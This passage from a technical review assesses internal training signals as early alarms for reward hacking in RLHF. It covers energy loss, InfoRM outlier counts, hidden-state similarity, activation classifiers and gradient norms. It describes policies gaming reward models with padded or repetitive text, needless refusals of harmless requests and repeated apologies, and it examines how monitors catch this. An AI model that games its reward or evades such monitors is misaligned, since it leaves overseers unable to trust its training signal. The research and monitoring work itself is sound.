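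Verma's own case of reward hacking shows how late a collapse alarm can be. His search agent earned separate points for correct answers and for good search behavior, and it learned to collect the behavior points without answering correctly. The average share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, while the training score had climbed to about 0.50. The run collapsed at step 1,302. With the dashboard's usual notice of 30 to 100 steps, the warning would have come between steps 1,202 and 1,272, at least 200 steps after the drop in accuracy was measurable.

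Verma's catalog of failures links KL divergence to overoptimization. In what he calls reference drift, the reward rises and the divergence climbs without limit while held-out scores fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. But divergence also climbs in healthy runs trained without a KL penalty, and Verma does not report whether it crosses a threshold before the scores drop. For failures driven by the reward, he relies on an independent evaluation and warns that exploitation of the reward cannot be detected from the reward itself.

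The polarization signal is the only one in the table that concerns overoptimization. The policy's polarization rose from 0.054 to 0.195 in the third round, one round before the external scores collapsed. *Deep Research as Rubric* calls it the most reliable early warning, but the researchers picked it from several indicators after seeing all five rounds, so the timing of the jump could be a coincidence.

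## Hidden-state norms and energy loss

Entropy, KL divergence and logit scale describe the policy's output probabilities. The policy computes those probabilities from its last hidden state, and a trainer can record the size of that state too. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for using this size as a sign of overoptimization. They found that a quantity based on the size of hidden states rises during PPO training and is unusually high in answers that exploit the reward model.

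### How to calculate energy loss

A norm reduces a vector to one number for its size. Miao and colleagues use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and call it the energy of the hidden state. If the hidden state $a$ enters a layer and $b$ leaves it, the layer's energy loss is the norm of $a$ minus the norm of $b$:

$$\Delta E = \sum_i |a_i| - \sum_i |b_i|$$

If the vector (3, −1, 2) enters a layer and (1, −1, 2) leaves it, the energy falls from 6 to 4 and the energy loss is 2. If (4, −1, 3) leaves instead, the energy rises to 8 and the energy loss is −2.

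The researchers average energy loss over all the tokens in an answer, so the result depends on the kind of text the answer contains as well as on the model. If 200 tokens of useful advice have an average energy loss of 100, and the policy then adds 300 tokens of repetitive encouragement with an average of 130, the average for the whole answer rises to 118 even though the useful part is unchanged.

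Energy loss can rise because the input norm grows or the output norm shrinks. In these experiments, most of the rise came from a shrinking output norm in the final layer. A developer could therefore probably get much the same information by recording only the output norm and watching for a fall.

Miao and colleagues chose the final layer after comparing all the layers of three models before and after training. It showed the largest and most consistent rise. Earlier layers sometimes rose too, but their behavior varied with the architecture, the training scheme and the data. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the final layer is more reliable because it holds richer information about meaning. Picking one layer after looking at all of them calls for some caution. If each of 32 layers were equally likely to move up or down, about four would rise in all three models by chance.

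### The experiments

The team trained four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The tasks were general dialogue, with a reward model trained on Anthropic's human preference data on helpful and harmless answers, and summarizing Reddit posts. Each policy was trained with PPO for one pass through its prompts, in batches of 64. The researchers left the KL penalty out of the main runs and tested it separately.

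GPT-4, rather than a gold reward model, compared the policy's answers with the reference model's at successive points in training. It also labeled individual dialogue answers as hacked or normal. An answer counted as hacked if it contained a lot of irrelevant material, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or kept repeating the same idea. One hacked answer on choosing soil for a cactus gave sound advice, then explained how to move a succulent outdoors.

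Two human annotators checked 200 of the dialogue cases and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5%. That agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 200 were hacked, because if only ten were, a labeler that called every answer normal would have scored 95%.

GPT-4 could not reliably recognize hacked summaries from simple instructions, so the researchers labeled the summaries with InfoRM, their earlier method that detects outliers in a reward model's internal representation. InfoRM's labels matched human judgment in 95% of 200 cases. The summary results therefore partly reflect agreement between two internal signals, which makes them weaker evidence of a link to quality than the dialogue results.

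Energy loss in the final layer rose gradually during PPO in all four models and on both tasks. Across the models and datasets, answers from the trained policies generally had a higher energy loss than answers from the reference models, and hacked answers had a higher energy loss than normal ones. GPT-4's preference for the PPO policies fell sharply later in training, so these runs did overoptimize.

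### From hacked answers to an alarm

Neither the paper nor its appendices give a threshold, detection rate, false-alarm rate or lead time. In slides for a talk on *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao (2025) describes an excessive increase in energy loss as a sign of the "onset" of reward hacking, but the slides contain no timing data either. The experiments therefore provide evidence mainly about sensitivity, the first of the five premises.

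The gradual rise in energy loss is the weaker of the two findings. It began while the policies were still improving, so it accompanied useful learning as well as overoptimization. The published results don't show that energy loss is more informative than a count of training steps, which also rises throughout a run.

The difference between hacked and normal answers is more promising, but it distinguishes answers from a trained policy, not steps in a training run. It could support an alarm if a few hacked answers changed the average quickly enough. Suppose hacked answers lie two standard deviations above normal ones and make up 10% of a batch of 64. The batch average then rises by 0.2 standard deviations of a single answer. Random variation between batches is about 0.125 on the same scale, so the shift is 1.6 times the noise. On a stable baseline, the CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ would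 detect it in 4 to 10 steps.

However, normal answers also had a higher energy loss after training. A rise of 0.2 standard deviations across all normal answers would move the batch average as much as the hacked answers would, so specificity is a greater obstacle than noise. Counting the answers above a high limit would reduce the effect of a small general drift, but it would still require finding a limit that normal answers rarely exceed late in a healthy run.

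Miao and colleagues published energy-loss curves only for plain PPO and for their own method, which penalizes changes in energy loss directly. They also trained policies using PPO with a KL penalty, which largely avoided hacking, although its gains were limited. Those runs could have served as a good control. Level energy loss in them would suggest that it responds to overoptimization and not to training in general. If it had risen as much as in plain PPO, an alarm based on it would have fired on runs that were not hacking.

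To test whether high energy loss comes from the trained model or from its text, the researchers could feed the hacked answers to the reference model and measure its energy loss on the same words. If the values were equally high, energy loss would be a property of repetitive or evasive text, and training need not have changed anything inside the model beyond its tendency to write such text. The statistic could still be useful, but it would need to improve on simpler ones such as answer length and the share of repeated phrases.

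### The theorem and its offset

The paper also offers a theoretical reason for the link. Hacked answers often drift away from the question, which suggests that they depend less on the prompt. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between prompt $X$ and answer $Y$ measures this dependence. It is zero if the policy chooses its answers without regard to the prompt, and it grows as the prompt becomes more informative about the answer. According to the theorem,

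$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta E + \alpha)^2\right]}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The constant $\sigma$ can be any positive number, and the offset $\alpha$ is the mean output norm minus the mean input norm. Miao and colleagues conclude that, as long as the energy loss stays below $-\alpha$, a rise in energy loss lowers this upper limit and so suppresses relevance to the prompt.

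The definition of the offset undermines this conclusion. The mean output norm minus the mean input norm is exactly minus the mean energy loss, so the expectation in the theorem is the variance of energy loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta E - \mathbb{E}[\Delta E])^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(\Delta E)$$

The theorem's limit on mutual information doesn't change when energy loss rises by the same amount on every prompt, because the variance stays the same. For example, if training raises the energy losses of three prompts from 90, 100 and 110 to 140, 150 and 160, the variance is 66.7 both before and after. This is a problem because the theorem is supposed to explain a general rise in energy loss.

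The conclusion would not follow even if the offset were fixed at its value for the reference model, which the paper does not propose. The expectation would then equal the variance plus the square of the rise in the mean. In the example, it would grow from 66.7 to about 2,567, so a higher energy loss would raise the limit.

The condition about staying below $-\alpha$ doesn't help, because $-\alpha$ is the mean energy loss. Raising the energy loss of a prompt below the mean brings it closer to the others and so reduces the variance. Hacked answers had a higher energy loss than normal ones, so on average they lie above the mean, where a further rise increases the limit. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on relevance above this threshold is an open question, so their analysis leaves out the answers that matter most for an alarm.

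A drop in the upper limit would also be weak evidence by itself. If the limit on mutual information falls from 50 nats to 40 while the actual value is 5, the actual value need not change. The theorem would explain a loss of relevance only if the limit were close to the actual value, and the paper does not estimate the gap.

The inequality is also wrong as stated. The theorem allows any positive $\sigma$. If energy loss has a standard deviation of 0.1, choosing $\sigma = 0.1$ gives an upper bound of about −0.88 nats on mutual information, which can never be negative. The error arises because the proof mishandles probability densities. A layer's output is fully determined by its input, so the proof describes it with a Dirac delta, a density that is infinite at one point, but then treats that density as if it could not exceed 1. The proof also uses a normal distribution over the norm, a single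 number, as if it were a distribution over the whole hidden state.

A later step uses Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of convex functions, to replace the mean input norm with each case's own input norm. This in effect assumes that the output norm has no more variance than the difference between the input and output norms. If the two norms have equal variances, this assumption is false whenever their correlation exceeds 0.5. Their correlation is probably high, because each layer adds its result to its input and passes on the sum.

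A second theorem in the paper gives an upper limit on mutual information that depends on the average squared norm of the output. This limit at least moves in the right direction, falling as the output norm shrinks. But the proof derives it from a tighter limit that depends on the variance of the norm. If two output norms fall from 90 and 110 to 80 and 100, the average square drops from 10,100 to 8,200, while the variance stays at 100. Only the looser limit falls, so its fall is not evidence that mutual information has changed. The proof also treats densities incorrectly, as the first one does.

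The paper has better support for the link in a direct measurement. For three of the models, the researchers calculated how much the prompt helps to predict the answer:

$$\text{dependency strength} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y) - \mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. If the prompt reduces an answer's perplexity from 20 to 8, the dependency strength is 0.6. Answers with excessive energy loss had a lower dependency strength, as the researchers expected. This result does not depend on the theorem. But the low scores may partly reflect repetition, which was one of the criteria for labeling an answer as hacked. Repetitive text is easy to predict from its own earlier words, so the prompt reduces its perplexity only a little, even when the answer is on topic.

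### Normalization before the logits

A natural guess is that a smaller last hidden state produces smaller logits and therefore a less confident policy. Modern language models break that connection. Llama, whose general design the other models in the experiments share, passes the last hidden state through a normalization layer before computing the logits. The layer, which Hugging Face's *modeling llama* implements under the name RMSNorm, divides each entry by the root mean square of all $d$ entries and multiplies it by a learned gain $g_i$:

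$$\hat h_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Halving every entry of $h$ halves both the numerator and the denominator, so the result stays the same. With gains of 1, the hidden states (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) both become (0.85, 1.13), although their L1 norms are 7 and 3.5. Both therefore give the same logits, entropy and KL divergence.

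It therefore matters whether the researchers measured the output norm before or after this normalization layer. Before the layer, the norm can halve without changing the policy's behavior. The training objective depends on the last hidden state only through the logits, so it does not directly reward shrinking that norm. Any shrinkage must be a by-product of other changes, such as a shift toward different text or parameter updates that also affect the direction of the hidden state. The shrinkage can still be a reliable warning sign, but there is less reason to expect it to behave the same way in another model.

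After normalization, the L1 norm measures how evenly the hidden state is spread across its entries rather than its overall size. With gains of 1, normalization fixes the sum of the squared entries at $d$, which is 4,096 for Llama3-8B. The L1 norm can then range from 64, if only one entry is nonzero, to 4,096, if all entries have the same magnitude. A falling norm would mean that the hidden state was becoming concentrated in fewer entries, which could change the logits.

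In an appendix, Miao and colleagues equate a layer with a transformer block, the repeating unit of attention and feed-forward steps. Llama-type blocks normalize the input to each of those steps, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.transformer* describes, and the final normalization comes after the last block. Taken literally, the definition means that the output norm is measured before the final normalization. But the paper never mentions the final normalization, so it is unclear whether the measurement came before or after it.

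It is easy to measure on the wrong side of the final normalization by accident. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that some models normalize the last hidden state before returning it. A developer who subtracts the norms of the last two returned hidden states might therefore be comparing a block's unnormalized input with its normalized output. If both vectors were half as large before the final normalization, the first norm would halve and the second would stay the same, so the difference could change even though the ratio between the block's input and output had not. A threshold set with one version of the measurement would not apply to the other.

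The units are uncertain as well. In Miao and colleagues' energy-loss method, the best penalty weight for dialogue was 35, so a change of 0.1 in energy loss would lower the reward by 3.5 points. The L1 norm of a vector with 4,096 entries would normally vary by much more than 0.1 from one answer to the next, so the code probably rescales the norm or the reward in a way that the published formula omits. Anyone reusing a numerical limit would need to know how this is done.

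### EPPO, a penalty on changes in energy loss

The method is called energy loss-aware PPO, or EPPO. Before training, the developer records the energy loss of the reference model's answer to each prompt. During training, EPPO subtracts a penalty for any departure from that value:

$$\hat r(y\mid x) = r(y\mid x) - \eta\,\left|\Delta E^{\text{ref}}(x) - \Delta E^{\text{policy}}(x)\right|$$

Here $r$ is the score from the reward model and $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. The absolute value penalizes a fall in energy loss as much as an equal rise, though in practice energy loss rose. The two values come from different answers to the same prompt, so a change in the text can trigger the penalty as easily as a change in the model.

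GPT-4 judged the results by comparing pairs of answers. For Llama3-8B, the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won and lost are below, and the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 72 / 9 | 69 / 11 | 62 / 14 | 81 / 9 |
| Plain PPO | 76 / 7 | 78 / 10 | 68 / 12 | 66 / 13 |
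| PPO with KL penalty | 59 / 11 | 46 / 21 | 51 / 20 | 57 / 18 |
| PPO with length penalty | 69 / 9 | 52 / 18 | 58 / 16 | 46 / 22 |

On the three dialogue sets, EPPO beat plain PPO by a wider margin than it beat the reference model. This suggests that plain PPO ended up worse than the reference model it started from, which would mean overoptimization was severe. On summaries, EPPO beat the reference model by the wider margin, so plain PPO probably still ended ahead of the reference model.

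EPPO's advantage over PPO with a KL penalty does not seem to depend on a badly chosen penalty or on using GPT-4 as the judge. Across five KL coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.5, EPPO won 51 to 65% of the AlpacaFarm comparisons and lost 16 to 20%. Two human judges, who did not know which method had produced each answer, preferred EPPO in 49% of AlpacaFarm comparisons and PPO with a KL penalty in 19%. The advantage was smaller on some other models. With Mistral-7B on harmlessness prompts, EPPO won 36% of comparisons against the KL penalty and lost 34%.

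EPPO also did better than several methods for improving the reward model. Against InfoRM used as a reward model, for example, it won 38 to 48% of comparisons on the four datasets and lost 20 to 25%. Combining EPPO with InfoRM did better than InfoRM alone.

These results are the best evidence that energy loss is related to quality. PPO normally treats the reward as a fixed number and changes only how probable each answer is, so it would not reinforce rescaling the last hidden state, which leaves every probability the same. The penalty works by making answers with an unusual energy loss less probable, which should not have helped if those answers were as good as the rest. The experiment therefore supports sensitivity more strongly than a rising curve does, although the benefit could still come from discouraging repetitive text.

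A penalty that applies throughout training can improve the final policy even if energy loss and quality change at the same moment, so such an improvement is not evidence of lead time. The runs also do not show that the scale of energy loss carries over between settings. Miao and colleagues chose $\eta$ by hand for each model and task from eight values between 5 and 40, and for Llama3-8B the best value was 35 for dialogue and 25 for summaries.

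Penalizing energy loss could also make it less useful as an alarm, as with any statistic that becomes part of the training objective.

### Evidence from other work

No other group appears to have published a test of energy loss as an alarm. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a later paper with the same lead author, instead detects hacking from outliers in a reward model's latent space.

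EPPO has not displaced the KL penalty either. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations in 2026 still used a KL penalty, while many other penalties had appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next. This is only indirect evidence about energy loss, because a team may drop a useful penalty to keep its training code manageable. But it means few developers are likely to have collected the records of healthy and hacked runs needed to set a threshold.

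Hong, Lee and colleagues argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that reward models generalize poorly to new inputs mainly because their hidden-state norms become too dispersed. They also call this failure over-optimization, but it arises while the reward model is learning from preference data, before any policy trains against it. A wide spread of norms might therefore help a developer identify a fragile reward model in advance, but it would not show when a policy had begun to exploit that model. This spread is also a different measurement from the average norm in the policy, which Miao's team found to shrink.

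## Outliers and similarity in hidden representations

A norm measures the size of a hidden state but not its direction, so two very different answers can have the same norm. Comparing whole hidden states preserves more information. A trainer can measure how far the policy's answers are from the starting model's, or how similar the policy's answers are to one another, and still log a single number per step. This requires a reference set of answers and sometimes a second model. The harder problem is that training is meant to change the answers, so distance from the starting model may indicate harm or only novelty.

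### The reward model behind the outlier count

In October 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposed the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the share of the policy's answers that would count as outliers among the starting model's answers. MOP uses hidden representations from InfoRM, the reward model that labeled the summaries in the energy-loss study, rather than from the policy.

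Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, had introduced this reward model to reduce overoptimization. An ordinary reward model computes its score directly from the last hidden state, which has thousands of entries. InfoRM first compresses that state into a latent vector $s$, typically with 128 entries, and computes the score from $s$ alone. For each answer, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every entry, and during training it draws $s$ from the resulting normal distribution. If annotators preferred answer $x^w$ to answer $x^l$, the loss is

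$$-\log \mathrm{logistic}\left(r(x^w)-r(x^l)\right) + \beta \sum_{x\in\{x^w,\,x^l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(s\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)$$

The first term is small when the model ranks the pair correctly. The second is the information bottleneck, and $\beta$ here sets its strength. An entry that follows the standard normal distribution for every answer adds no penalty, but it carries no information. If an answer shifts the mean of an entry to 2, the penalty is 2 nats times $\beta$. The model therefore keeps a distinction between answers only if it improves the ranking enough to offset this penalty. The bottleneck cannot remove a misleading feature that reliably predicts the annotators' choices, because the loss contains no other information about what people want.

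### From distances to a share of outliers

To compute MOP, a developer first has the starting model answer a set of prompts and passes the answers through InfoRM. The mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the latent vectors describe where ordinary answers lie and how they vary. For each later answer from the policy, the developer computes the squared Mahalanobis distance and a p-value:

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu), \qquad p = 1 - F_k(d^2)$$

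$F_k$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, one for each entry of $s$. If the starting model's vectors are normally distributed, $p$ is the probability that one of its answers lies at least this far from the mean. MOP is the share of answers with $p$ below 0.01.

The covariance matrix scales each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose $s$ has two uncorrelated entries with variances of 4 and 0.25, and two new answers each lie at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, one along each axis. Dividing each squared distance by the variance along its axis gives 1 and 16, with p-values of 0.61 and 0.0003, so only the second answer is an outlier.

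If the policy has not changed, a batch of 256 answers should contain about 2.6 flagged ones. About 0.5% of batches would contain eight or more by chance. A developer who set the alarm at eight and checked an independent batch at each of 500 steps would get a false alarm in about 90% of healthy runs. Checking every 20 steps would reduce that to 11%.

The alarm could be quite sensitive. If every hacked answer were an outlier, about half of all batches would reach eight flags once 2% of answers were hacks, and nearly all would at 5%. Researchers who date onset by counting exploits have used shares of 10 to 50%, so the alarm would give some lead time. It would be less sensitive with smaller batches. With 64 answers, the batch size in the published PPO runs, a similar false-alarm rate requires four flags, or 6% of the batch.

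The actual false-alarm rate would be higher than the nominal 1%, because errors in estimating the covariance matrix make new answers look too distant. For 128 entries, the matrix contains 8,256 separate numbers. Even with normally distributed data, a matrix estimated from 1,000 starting answers would flag about 14% of unchanged answers, or 37 in a batch of 256. With 10,000 starting answers, the rate would be about 1.4%.

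The researchers also apply an extra mapping that makes hacked answers stand out more, and they filter out distant samples so that the rest look closer to normal. Both steps affect the rate. Dropping the most distant answers from the starting model shrinks the covariance, so more unchanged answers will exceed the limit. A developer can avoid relying on the theoretical rate by computing MOP on fresh answers from the starting model and using the result as the baseline.

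### How MOP behaved during training

The researchers trained Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts. They measured MOP on the helpful, harmless and AlpacaFarm datasets, and on 15 datasets in total for Llama2-7B. With an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the policy also fell late in training.

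GPT-4 labeled individual answers as hacked or normal, using much the same criteria as in the energy loss study. The hacked answers lay much farther from the starting model's mean than the normal ones. Normal answers from the trained policy stayed close to the starting model's answers, which is an encouraging sign that outliers indicate hacking and not just any change in the policy.

MOP also differed between runs. It stayed low when the policy trained against InfoRM, and GPT-4's preference did not collapse on helpful prompts. Weakening the bottleneck by setting $\beta$ below 0.1 brought back the late rise in MOP, and 0.1 also gave the best win rate. These differences suggest that MOP is sensitive to overoptimization, but InfoRM supplied both the reward and the space in which the researchers measured outliers, so the measure is not independent of the reward. In another set of runs, the researchers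 penalized Mahalanobis distance directly, so a low MOP there is what training aimed for. Healthy runs with an unrelated reward would be a cleaner test.

The paper does not report how many steps separate the rise in MOP from the fall in GPT-4's preference, so the lead time is unknown. It reports that the rise coincides with the appearance of outliers, but this adds little because MOP counts outliers.

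InfoRM stays frozen while the policy trains, so it always maps the same text to the same distribution of latent vectors. This keeps the baseline fixed, but it also prevents MOP from detecting a change inside the policy before that change reaches its answers. In this respect, MOP is closer to the agent that read CHERRL's training logs than to a norm. MOP could give early warning only by detecting hacked answers while they are still rare.

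### Harm or novelty in 128 dimensions

Squared distance has no sign, so an answer far better than anything the starting model wrote is as much of an outlier as a far worse one. The bottleneck helps by discarding differences unrelated to human preferences, but an improving policy should also move along directions related to those preferences.

Small, harmless shifts across many entries can add up to a large rise in MOP. If useful learning moves every entry of a 128-entry vector by 0.35 standard deviations, MOP rises from 1% to about 9%, and a batch of 256 contains 23 flags instead of fewer than three. A large shift in one direction can raise MOP less. The average squared distance of an unchanged answer is 128, and answers are flagged above about 168. If a stock phrase shifts answers by three standard deviations in one direction, their average squared distance rises only to 137, and about 4%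 of them are flagged. MOP therefore measures how unusual answers are overall, which does not necessarily match the size of any particular exploit.

The finding that normal answers stay near those of the starting model comes from chat models learning to give more helpful and less harmful answers, and it may not hold for other tasks either. A policy that learned to write in a new format or call a tool might produce good answers unlike any in the reference set.

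### What MOP costs, and its use for early stopping

Once the latent vector is available, computing the distance takes only about 16,000 multiplications for 128 entries. Obtaining the vector takes far more computation. If InfoRM is already the reward model, each answer passes through it anyway. If the reward comes from another model or a program, the developer must train InfoRM on preference data and run every monitored answer through a second large network. The statistic therefore adds the least computation in runs where InfoRM already reduces hacking, although it is needed more in the other runs.

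The simpler substitutes tested in the published comparisons did not work. For Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm, Euclidean distances for hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily, and cosine distances clustered near zero for both. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representations did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

The researchers also used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B early against an ordinary reward model. On AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpful prompts, the resulting policies had higher win rates than those trained to the end or with a KL penalty. But the researchers report no threshold for stopping, so it is unclear whether they fixed one in advance. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that any well-timed stop can match a KL penalty, so MOP would still have to outperform stopping at a fixed step.

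MOP replaced an earlier statistic, the Cluster Separation Index. To compute the index, Miao and colleagues grouped the policy's latent vectors into clusters and measured the Euclidean distance from each cluster's center to the nearest starting answer. They multiplied each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and added the results. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index for Anthropic's helpful prompts jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

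Doubling the number of answers roughly doubles this index, so it has no natural threshold. The 2024 paper suggests stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. If the first two changes were independent noise, the second would be over ten times the first about 6% of the time, so the rule needs a warm-up period. The rule can also miss a steady rise. The paper acknowledges that the index has some latency and requires generating extra answers to the test prompts. It includes simulations with a gold reward model but reports the index only for runs without one, so the results don't show whether the index jumps before or after the gold score peaks.

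### Validation loss of the reward model

A developer might prefer to check the reward model before training the policy, but in experiments from 2023, a reward model's validation loss did not predict its robustness to overoptimization. This loss is easy to compute and measures how well the model ranks pairs of answers held back from its training.

The accuracy figures in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* support the same conclusion. For Mistral-7B, the ordinary reward model correctly ranked 73.7% of held-out helpful pairs and 73.6% of harmless pairs. InfoRM scored 73.6% and 73.4%, yet policies trained against it held up much better. This is probably because held-out pairs resemble the reward model's training data, while optimization pushes the policy toward answers that don't. InfoRM did somewhat better on benchmarks from outside the training data, scoring 72.1% on RewardBench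 compared with 70.0% for the ordinary model.

The reward model is frozen during policy training, so its validation loss stays the same for the whole run. Even if that loss perfectly predicted robustness, it could not show when overoptimization begins.

### Similarity between answers

Using the policy's own hidden states would avoid the need for a second network. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared these states for hacked and normal answers. For each of 100 queries from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, they sorted eight hacked and eight normal answers by hand, giving 1,600 answers. They averaged the last-layer hidden states of Llama3-8B-Instruct over the tokens of each answer and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

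The average similarity was 0.67 between hacked answers, 0.75 between normal answers, and 0.45 between a hacked answer and a normal one. The difference between the two groups is a more useful finding than the similarity within each group.

It does not lead to a simple alarm based on average similarity. If a share $q$ of answers are hacks, the expected similarity of two answers to the same query is

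$$0.67\,q^2 + 0.45\cdot 2q(1-q) + 0.75\,(1-q)^2$$

The average falls from 0.75 with no hacks to a minimum of 0.58 when 58% of answers are hacks, then rises to 0.67 when all are, the same value as when 15% are. A drop could still be an early sign of hacking, but a healthy policy that learned to give more varied answers would also produce one.

The sample is large enough to show a difference on average, but it comes from one model. The researchers also chose answers that fit clearly into one group or the other, and borderline answers, which matter most early in a run, might be harder to separate. The difference may also come mostly from the text of the answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model had learned to favor apologies and the policy kept producing them. An apology and a real answer to the same question would probably have different hidden states in any language model.

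Comparing each answer with the starting model's normal answers would avoid the ambiguity of the average, but the policy's hidden states for the same text change as training proceeds. Huang and colleagues passed the same answer through the policy at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240 and found that the hidden states differed markedly between steps. A distance measured this way would grow during training even if quality stayed the same. InfoRM avoids this problem because it is frozen.

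In the same paper's main experiment, Huang and colleagues fed the policy's hidden states into the reward model and updated part of that model during training. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. The better policy had also moved further from its reference model, as measured by KL divergence, which is a reason not to equate distance with harm.

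### Classifiers trained on examples of hacking

A classifier can learn which differences between hidden states indicate hacking, instead of treating every large difference as suspicious. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built one for Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that game their evaluation criteria.

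For each of the last four layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a learned set of about 8,000. They reduced the features to fewer dimensions and trained a logistic regression to tell the two versions of the model apart. The detector averages the resulting probabilities over tokens and layers and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5.

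The team tested the detector on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets. The detector's training had not included these models. The table gives its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measured against GPT-4o's judgments.

| Share of hacking examples | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
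| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The scores are good, but a false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from them. An F1 of 0.76 could mean that about a quarter of the flags are wrong and the detector misses about a quarter of the hacks, or that one of these error rates is higher and the other lower. The perfect scores in the first row are also hard to interpret. If GPT-4o found no hacks among those answers, F1 for detecting hacks would be undefined, so the calculation may have treated honest answers as the target.

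Wilhelm and colleagues use "early" to mean early within an answer. In Llama, the estimated probability of hacking was highest near the start of the model's reasoning, while in Qwen it rose toward the end. They tested only finished models, so they did not measure lead time in training steps. They also caution that they used only one hacking benchmark, a few models and an AI judge.

The detector needs labeled examples of both hacked and healthy answers because logistic regression learns its weights from the differences between them. A norm or a Mahalanobis distance has a fixed formula, so a developer needs only healthy data to set a threshold, though evaluating the alarm still requires hacked runs. To build a classifier, a developer must first find or create examples of the kind of hacking it is meant to detect, then train new autoencoders and classifiers for each base model.

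The labels help only with hacks that resemble the examples. Suppose honest answers cluster around (0, 0) and the known hacks around (4, 0), so the classifier flags any answer whose first coordinate exceeds 2. It would miss a new exploit at (0, 4), which a distance measure would flag. But if the answers at (0, 4) came from a useful new skill, the distance measure would raise a false alarm, while the classifier would correctly ignore them.

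The published test does not show whether the classifier recognizes harm or just the style of its training data. The labels record which version of the model wrote each answer, not whether the answer was a hack, and every test model was trained on a mixture of the same two datasets. A model fine-tuned on a third, harmless dataset would be a better control. If the classifier flagged that model's answers, it would be responding to unfamiliar fine-tuning and not specifically to hacking.

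## Gradient norms and the direction of weight updates

Hidden-state norms and distances describe the model at one moment. The gradient describes how the next update will change it, so it might react to a new exploit while few answers contain it. Most trainers already compute the gradient's length at every step, to shrink gradients that exceed a limit. For a batch of $N$ answers, the gradient in its simplest form is

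$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $y_i$. The gradient norm is the Euclidean length of this vector, so a gradient of (3, 4) has a norm of 5. The size of the update also depends on the learning rate and the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice, rescales the gradient, so doubling the norm need not double the change in the parameters.

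### From a small gradient to an accurate reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that keeping the gradient norm small steers a policy toward regions where the proxy reward is accurate.

Keeping the gradient norm small favors flat maxima, where a slight change in the parameters barely lowers the expected proxy reward. The reward difference between two nearby parameter settings is at most the distance between them times the largest gradient norm on the line joining them. The norm has to be small across the whole neighborhood, because it is zero at the top of any smooth peak, sharp or flat. In practice, sampling noise keeps a policy slightly off the top, where the norm is larger for sharper peaks. For example, on the curve $-k\phi^2/2$, at a distance of 0.1 from the peak, the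 norm is 0.1 if $k = 1$ and 10 if $k = 100$.

A flat maximum, in turn, makes it unlikely that two nearly identical outputs receive very different rewards. The proof covers a policy that outputs a point in a continuous space by adding normal noise $Z$ to a mean. Suppose that moving the mean by up to $D$ lowers the expected proxy reward by at most $\ell$, and that the slope of the proxy changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance. The slope at the mean is then at most

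$$G = \frac{\ell}{D} + \frac{\kappa D}{2} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

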